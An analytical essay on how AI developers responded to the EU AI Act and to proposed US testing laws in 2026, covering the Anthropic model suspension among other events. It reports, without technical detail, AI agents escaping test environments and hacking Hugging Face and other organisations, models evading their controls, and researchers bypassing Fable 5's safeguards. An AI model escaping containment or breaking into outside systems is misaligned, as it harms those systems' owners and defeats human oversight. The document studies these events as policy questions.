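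Meta's reference to legal uncertainty is harder to accept at face value, because by refusing to sign it gave up the certainty that the Commission offers signatories and had to prove compliance another way. It presumably expected the code's specific promises to be a greater burden than the uncertainty. As with SB 1047, Meta had a particular reason to expect the rules to be burdensome, because anyone could download its Llama models. Self-interest would therefore explain the refusal well, but so would a sincere belief that the rules were bad.

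On 31 July xAI said it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as overreach. According to the Commission's list, xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

By signing only the safety chapter, xAI revealed more about its objections than a full signature or refusal would have. That chapter deals with catastrophic risk, and signing it fits the company's stated belief that such rules are warranted. But signing probably also required little extra work, because xAI had already promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework. The copyright chapter could restrict the training material that xAI needs for every new model.

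Some of the full signatories also had doubts. Google said it would sign but worried that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, particularly if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Anthropic was more positive and said the code reflected transparency and safety principles it had long supported. It already had a safety framework, so it may have signed because it agreed with the code, because complying would take little extra work, or both.

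### The request for a delay

A week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They complained that the EU's digital rules were unclear and overlapped. They had a point about timing, at least on the rules for general-purpose models. The code explaining those duties had been due in May and was still unpublished, and the duties would begin on 2 August.

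The request appealed to fairness, because companies can hardly prepare for duties that nobody has explained. Granting it would also have saved the companies two years of costs. The request did not necessarily reflect public opinion, since German respondents in the seven-country experiment strongly preferred safety to innovation.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied the next day that the Commission would not stop the clock, grant a grace period or pause. The Commission kept to the timetable for general-purpose models. But it later proposed delaying the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants, and legislators agreed. Those rules will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*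 (2026).

Most of the companies behind the letter use AI or build it into products rather than train frontier models, so they probably cared more about this delay. Mistral, which does train frontier models, asked for a delay and then signed the code within weeks, which suggests a company may resist a deadline while preparing to meet it.

### Signing and complying

A company's signature is weak evidence that it follows the code. The AI Office said that during the code's first year it would treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Developers send their full model reports to the AI Office, but the public sees at most a summary.

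The AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026, several civil-society groups and researchers complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training material. When the first year ended, more than 30 companies had neither published a sufficiently detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The duty was already law, but nobody could yet fine them for breaching it. Some may not have realised that it applied to them, because the EU's definition of a general-purpose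 model covers many small ones.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order companies to reduce risks. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Regnier as saying that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

The Commission can also fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. *Article 101*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings with the provider and give it a hearing.

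For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, 300 times SB 53's limit for a violation. If skipping a test would gain the company $40 million, that fine should deter it once the chance of punishment exceeds about 13 per cent (40 ÷ 300).

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and sent a separate set of requests to the companies without training summaries. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents such providers, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

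The safety questions followed several serious incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In October Virkkunen confirmed that both companies and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews article reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

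The companies answered the first requests, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Such a company may fail to report an incident even if it is willing to comply.

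In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. It had not announced any fine or restriction on a model under these rules.

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, the Act therefore does not cover the escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports that view, since it covers risks from a model's development. The Hugging Face attack also took place before the Commission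 could fine anyone, which may give OpenAI a further defence.

Politics could also make fines less likely. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law. Even a large maximum fine deters little if companies doubt the Commission will dare to impose it.

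### Obeying a rule one rejects

If companies complied mainly out of fear, their behaviour should have changed around 2 August 2026, but so far there is little public sign that it did. The large signatories had joined a year earlier. Soares reported three days before the deadline that Meta had still not signed, and Meta was not on the Commission's list of signatories in September. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the AI Office's questions, but they had provided documents before being formally asked. Any change in how they test models since the summer could be a response to the incidents themselves.

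The timing is only weak evidence against coercion, though. Companies had known since 2024 when the penalties would begin, so those that signed in 2025 may have been preparing for them. Coercion, which Hurd distinguishes from self-interest and from belief in a rule's legitimacy, can work before penalties take effect.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it did not refuse to obey the Act. A company in its position can evaluate its models to avoid losing 3 per cent of its turnover or access to the European market, even if it thinks the rules are mistaken and the code is an abuse of power. Meta has publicly disputed that these rules are correct or fair, so if it complies, it probably does so for other reasons, which could be fear of punishment or a general habit of obeying laws it has lobbied against. It is not publicly known how thoroughly Meta complies.

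Meta could also keep a model out of Europe. In 2024 it withheld from the EU new Llama models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute then was over data protection, but a company can respond to the AI Act in the same way. This would break no rule, but Europeans would not get the model, and it would not have to be tested under the Act.

The companies that had not published training summaries may be a better test than Meta of whether coercion works. For a year they were legally required to publish them but faced no risk of a fine, and they did not comply. If most of them publish now that the AI Office has written to them, the threat of a fine will be a likely reason, although some may only have needed a reminder.

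The dispute over the research exemption could be just as informative about OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lawyers are right, the two companies cannot be fined under the Act for what their models do in tests before release. If they then keep telling the Commission when an agent escapes, they must have a reason other than fear of a fine.

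## Federal testing in the United States, 2026

In early December 2026 the United States had no federal law requiring developers to test their most capable AI models, although large majorities of Americans favour one in polls. The government evaluates these models only with their developers' consent, whereas the European Union can fine a developer that fails to evaluate them. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make testing compulsory, and they disagree most over who should run the tests and whether anyone should be able to stop a release after a bad result.

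### Testing by agreement

The government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let its predecessor test their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in spring 2026 to let CAISI evaluate theirs. These agreements are voluntary, so CAISI can warn a company about a dangerous model but cannot delay its release.

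This kind of testing places little burden on a developer. The developer gets help from officials with access to classified knowledge about weapons, and still decides for itself when to release. A company would sign such an agreement if it thought tests were necessary, or if it hoped to persuade Congress that no law was needed, as biotechnology companies did in 1977.

The White House was also considering an executive order that spring. President Trump signed it at the beginning of June, and it left testing voluntary. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes the order's approach as "voluntary preclearance".

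The administration had already opposed compulsory rules in the states. In February it told the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which resembled California's SB 53, had unanimous approval from a House committee but died in the Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent despite the White House's opposition to his bill, though many things affect primaries.

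In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

### Five proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft and covers only frontier models. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal already had a bill from 2025, and three other senators were negotiating a new one. Anthropic also wrote a draft, which Politico published in October. Unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, these five proposals would not pause development across the industry.

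| Proposal | Who tests | Who pays | Who can block a model | Threshold for blocking | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private evaluators with a CAISI licence | Developers; CAISI gets $100 million a year, plus fees | Nobody on grounds of danger alone | None | Overrides laws aimed at model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Private evaluators with a Commerce Department licence | Developers | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Bars new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
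| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A federal programme at the Department of Energy | The government | Release is illegal if the developer does not take part | Training above 10²⁶ operations | No override |
| Senate draft | In dispute | Unsettled | The government, subject to a court challenge | Unsettled | Overrides some |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators on a Commerce Department register | Developers | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

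The Great American AI Act would have gone further than SB 53. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that a licensed evaluator would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough.

The draft met resistance mostly because of its effect on the states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the three-year override and warned that technology companies would use it to get state laws struck down in court.

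### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The FRONTIER Act applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All such companies would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. The other duties depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- With revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
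- With revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, it must also keep a licensed evaluator, which can see its unredacted records at any time and judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

A newcomer that had spent $8 billion would not need a licensed evaluator, however capable its model.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes how the government could halt a model:

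1. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order restricting the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding.
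4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Four days of a single violation would cancel out a $40 million gain from a launch.

The developer hires and pays its own evaluator, so it has a reason to look for a lenient one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, tries to counter this through licensing. Evaluators must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they lose their licence if a model they verified has inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. An evaluator that finds a problem therefore protects itself by reporting it. How well this works depends on whether Commerce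 learns of weaknesses that evaluators missed or ignored.

The bill sets a looser standard for adequate safeguards than its penalties suggest. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In a hypothetical case, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 per cent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected harm is $20 billion. Many people would reject that gamble, particularly because the developer and its customers would get much of the benefit while everyone shared the risk.

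Commerce could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models may fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

### Government testers or private ones

Hawley and Blumenthal want the government to conduct the evaluations. In September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They cited the summer's incidents in which AI agents hacked into outside systems.

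The same question divided the other Senate talks, between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) says in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts on testing. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. The senators had not published any text by then.

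Khan gives a practical argument for government testers. Governments usually license private assessors when officials have too much work to do themselves, but only about five companies build frontier models. Officials could assess all of them without waiting for a new profession to develop, and they would not rely on the companies for their pay. The government would still have to recruit people who had worked at those companies, because few others have the expertise, and those recruits might hope to go back.

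### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security programme. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a model could be stopped only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

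The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in almost the same terms, so the figures, though they sound high, are not what makes the draft weaker than its rivals. They also apply to harm a model threatens to cause, so the government can act before anyone dies.

The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce stop a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires Commerce to persuade a federal judge in Washington first. The model can stay in use until the judge rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

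Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not ask the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Listing only the downsides of blocking the model would help the developer's lawyers argue their case, though a judge would presumably consider the harm anyway, since Commerce could not win without proving the danger.

Critics also object to the evaluators, who would register with Commerce and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but could certify their own competence. Laboratories could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The fee rule would not prevent this, because a laboratory that disliked a report could pay for it and hire a different evaluator next time.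 Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Bullock nevertheless called the proposal "pretty reasonable". He said it went further than other frontier laboratories had gone, but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, a harsher critic, thinks its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that carry out AI research are better than that bill's. Anthropic's spokesperson said the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

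There is also a serious case for involving a judge, because an official with the power to halt dangerous models could use it against a company that has angered the president. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after the administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company fears enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

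He may be right, but people with no stake in Anthropic could want the same protection from arbitrary power. The FRONTIER Act already offers a hearing, puts the burden of proof on the Secretary and allows an appeal to the courts. Anthropic's draft gives developers more than that, which suggests that fairness was not its only concern. Still, a company that had lost nearly three weeks of business to an official order might reply that a hearing afterwards comes too late.

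Press reports emphasized a clause in Anthropic's version that would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, but it would bar other federal bodies only from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. The reports mention no such limit in Anthropic's version, so it may also rule out orders on other grounds, such as export control.

### "Absent a strong federal law"

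In June Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Its October draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The two positions are strictly compatible, because a company can defend state laws until Congress passes a strong law and also propose what Congress should pass. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* nevertheless calls them a contradiction.

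The main dispute is over whether the draft is strong. It would replace Illinois's audit law, for instance, with evaluations that no public body sets standards for. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now. If he is right, the draft is weaker on that point than having no federal law, which is hard to reconcile with the June statement.

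The draft is also hard to reconcile with the framework Anthropic published the same month. Khan compares that framework to aircraft testing, since the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The draft instead requires convincing a judge that there is an imminent risk of mass casualties, which is a much harder condition to meet than a failed test. Anthropic's spokesperson nevertheless said that the draft represents the framework's proposals.

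Within days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Most of the critics who mattered were AI safety advocates. Anthropic has more to lose from their anger than its competitors do because it presents itself as the careful company.

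### A mandatory test that cannot stop a release

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It had published a detailed framework on 2 June. Khan's commentary covers that framework clause by clause, so her criticisms apply to OpenAI's proposal and not to Anthropic's draft or any bill in Congress.

OpenAI proposed that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

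A developer that disagreed with CAISI could therefore release its model anyway. It would have to publish the findings and its response, which might embarrass it, and it could face lawsuits if the model later did severe harm. Khan thinks this combination of publication and liability is workable for most of the framework. It is weakest for catastrophes, because publishing the findings does not prevent the release and a lawsuit cannot undo the harm.

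The deadline weakens the test further. If CAISI can finish *c* evaluations in time and developers submit *n* models, where *n* is larger than *c*, then

share released without a finished evaluation = 1 − *c* ÷ *n*

Suppose CAISI can finish four evaluations and developers submit ten models. Six models would be released without a completed evaluation, and two still would be if CAISI doubled its capacity. The rule would be weakest when developers submitted the most models, and they might learn that submitting several at once benefits them.

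CAISI's budget therefore determines whether the test is meaningful. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year. At that level, Khan expects the main difficulty to be the cost of hiring experts away from industry and building secure computing facilities, since the tests themselves are fairly cheap to run.

Under one of her remedies, a missed deadline could bring a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would shift the burden of a slow regulator from the public to the developer, who could fairly complain about losing months because an agency was short of staff. An extension with a fixed end would split the burden between them.

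A testing requirement can also fail to constrain companies because nobody has agreed on what the test measures. OpenAI's framework does not define "severe risk", though several of its duties depend on the term. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how close AI systems are to improving themselves without people. CAISI would have to develop the methods with the companies it was testing. Khan warns that even a neutral law would amount to an industry-run regime if industry effectively wrote the benchmarks.

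She also worries that Congress could override state laws before federal tests are ready. OpenAI wanted Congress to copy the main state laws into federal law and then override them. Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop its tests, and neither set of rules would work properly in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act could open a similar but smaller gap. It gives Commerce 180 days to write the rules for evaluators and large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks, but its summary mentions no delay in overriding state laws.

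OpenAI's position has been fairly consistent. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that federal agencies should handle such risks, and in 2026 it proposed that a federal agency do so. But the proposal would not have let the agency block OpenAI's releases, so it is weak evidence that the company would accept a rule that could block them.

### The president and the accord

Trump was unimpressed by companies that asked for rules. On 14 September he dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Around the same time he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

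His question assumes that companies support only rules that profit them. One answer that doesn't dispute this assumption is that the proposed rules would not bankrupt anyone. OpenAI's proposal would let the developer decide whether to release a model, and Anthropic's would make a halt difficult to obtain.

House Speaker Mike Johnson took a milder position than Trump. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Solender reported that the House would not act on AI before the November elections.

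On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord on AI with six technology executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, as voluntary. The accord left room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty, though it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

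OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for federal rules with more legal force, so the accord required less than they said they wanted. Meta's Zuckerberg, by contrast, urged the government in August to lower barriers for open models, which anyone can download, and suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. By signing, Meta accepted an outside auditor, which may have been a real concession or an easy way to make a law less likely.

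### After the midterm elections

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than testing.

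Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she released a summary in which the bill would set a minimum standard, overriding only state laws that protect people less. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

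A federal floor addresses the objection that Congress would replace state protections with weaker ones. But industry would not get most of what it wanted, because developers could still face different rules in different states. Somebody would also have to decide which law protects more. A state might require more frequent audits than Congress but set lower fines, and either law could be judged more protective.

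Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued at a meeting on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. Fiefia told the same meeting that states should keep authority over issues such as fraud and children's safety, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers has a point about AI laws in general, but it hardly applies to the FRONTIER Act or Fiefia's Utah bill, because almost no small business trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

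Senators of both parties still say they want a law. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, lists strong requirements for third-party evaluation among his priorities, and Cruz hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But the Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on what a final bill should include or whether it should override state laws.

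Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats will have 56 from January, so they will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a testing bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

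## The pauses of 2026: ordered and self-imposed

Two leading AI developers stopped some of their work in 2026, though no American AI safety law required them to. In June, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. During the summer and in September, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training without being ordered to. A few months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause, arguing that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe.

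### The promise Anthropic gave up

From September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version with this promise, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model would cross one, for example, if it could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon. Anthropic would then take these steps:

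1. It would apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.
2. If those were not ready, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
3. If temporary measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete it if the danger was theft.
4. It would pause the training of any model at least as capable until its protection against theft was good enough.

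A footnote added an exception. If a competitor crossed a threshold without similar safeguards and put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic replaced this system on 24 February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to delay a model in two situations:

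- It has a significant lead. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead.
- Its competitors are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

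Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. Neither applies in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic was most worried about. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

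This is the race argument applied to companies. It bears on whether pausing is the right policy, since it implies that a lone pause would not reduce the danger, but it also serves Anthropic's interests. Anthropic (2026) says that it introduced its existing safeguards alone and without an unreasonable burden, but that the next levels might be impossible without help from others. By this account, Anthropic kept the policy while the burden was manageable and changed it before the burden became heavy, as a purely self-interested company would have done.

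However, such a company could also have escaped its promise less publicly. Anthropic could have relied on the footnote, or defined the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet. It considered the second option but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it dropped the promise openly and exposed itself to criticism it might have avoided.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. One reason is that the old promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have led to heavy costs or a pause. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still see a loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a published report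 that the risk is too high will not get the same reaction. They also argue that a company that believes it cannot act alone should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's October draft bill did this only in part, because it would have let a model stay in use until a judge ruled against it.

The February version also dropped cyberattacks, which Anthropic had previously listed as a capability to watch. This now looks unfortunate, because the pauses that followed were mostly about models that could hack or get around their controls. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

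### How the government took two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 and received approval to release it, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

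Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

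The order therefore stopped the use of two finished models, but Anthropic remained free to train new ones. It was closer to a product recall than to the pause campaigners want.

Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them find software flaws. Lutnick's stated fear was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

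- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to an expert whom Reuters consulted, the department had never used this power before.
- The department's export regulations let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

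Neither power seems to cover what Lutnick did. The second is aimed at particular countries, whereas his order applied to foreigners from every country. More importantly, export law controls the transfer of goods and technology, and Anthropic's customers never receive the model, but send it questions over the internet and get answers. In three published opinions since 2009, the department itself had treated remote access to software as something other than an export. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

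The government could reply that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the regulations do not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can work backwards from the program to its source code.

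*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter sent to Lutnick on 18 June, says the order appears to be "a significant new application" of export controls. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. At a House hearing in July, the official in charge of export controls said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

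### Obeying while objecting

Anthropic announced the same day that it would comply, but it objected to the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the reported technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by law, but said this order did not meet that standard.

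The factual objection seems to have been sound. In later tests by Anthropic, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter supporting its position.

Coercion explains well why Anthropic obeyed an order that it considered mistaken and unfair. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic could hardly have disobeyed unnoticed, because anyone could see whether the models were still online. Reuters also reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which would have made a criminal case especially damaging. But Anthropic called the order a "legal directive", and it may also obey legal orders as a matter of course, whatever it thinks of their content.

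Informally, the government made its condition for lifting the order fairly clear. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the safety problem and that Fable would then return to general release. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

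By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also said that the same rules should be set out in law and apply to its rivals.

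The agreement did not provide the fair process that Anthropic had asked for. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

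Anthropic's rivals did not have to withdraw anything, which made the order look selective. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But politics probably doesn't fully explain the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

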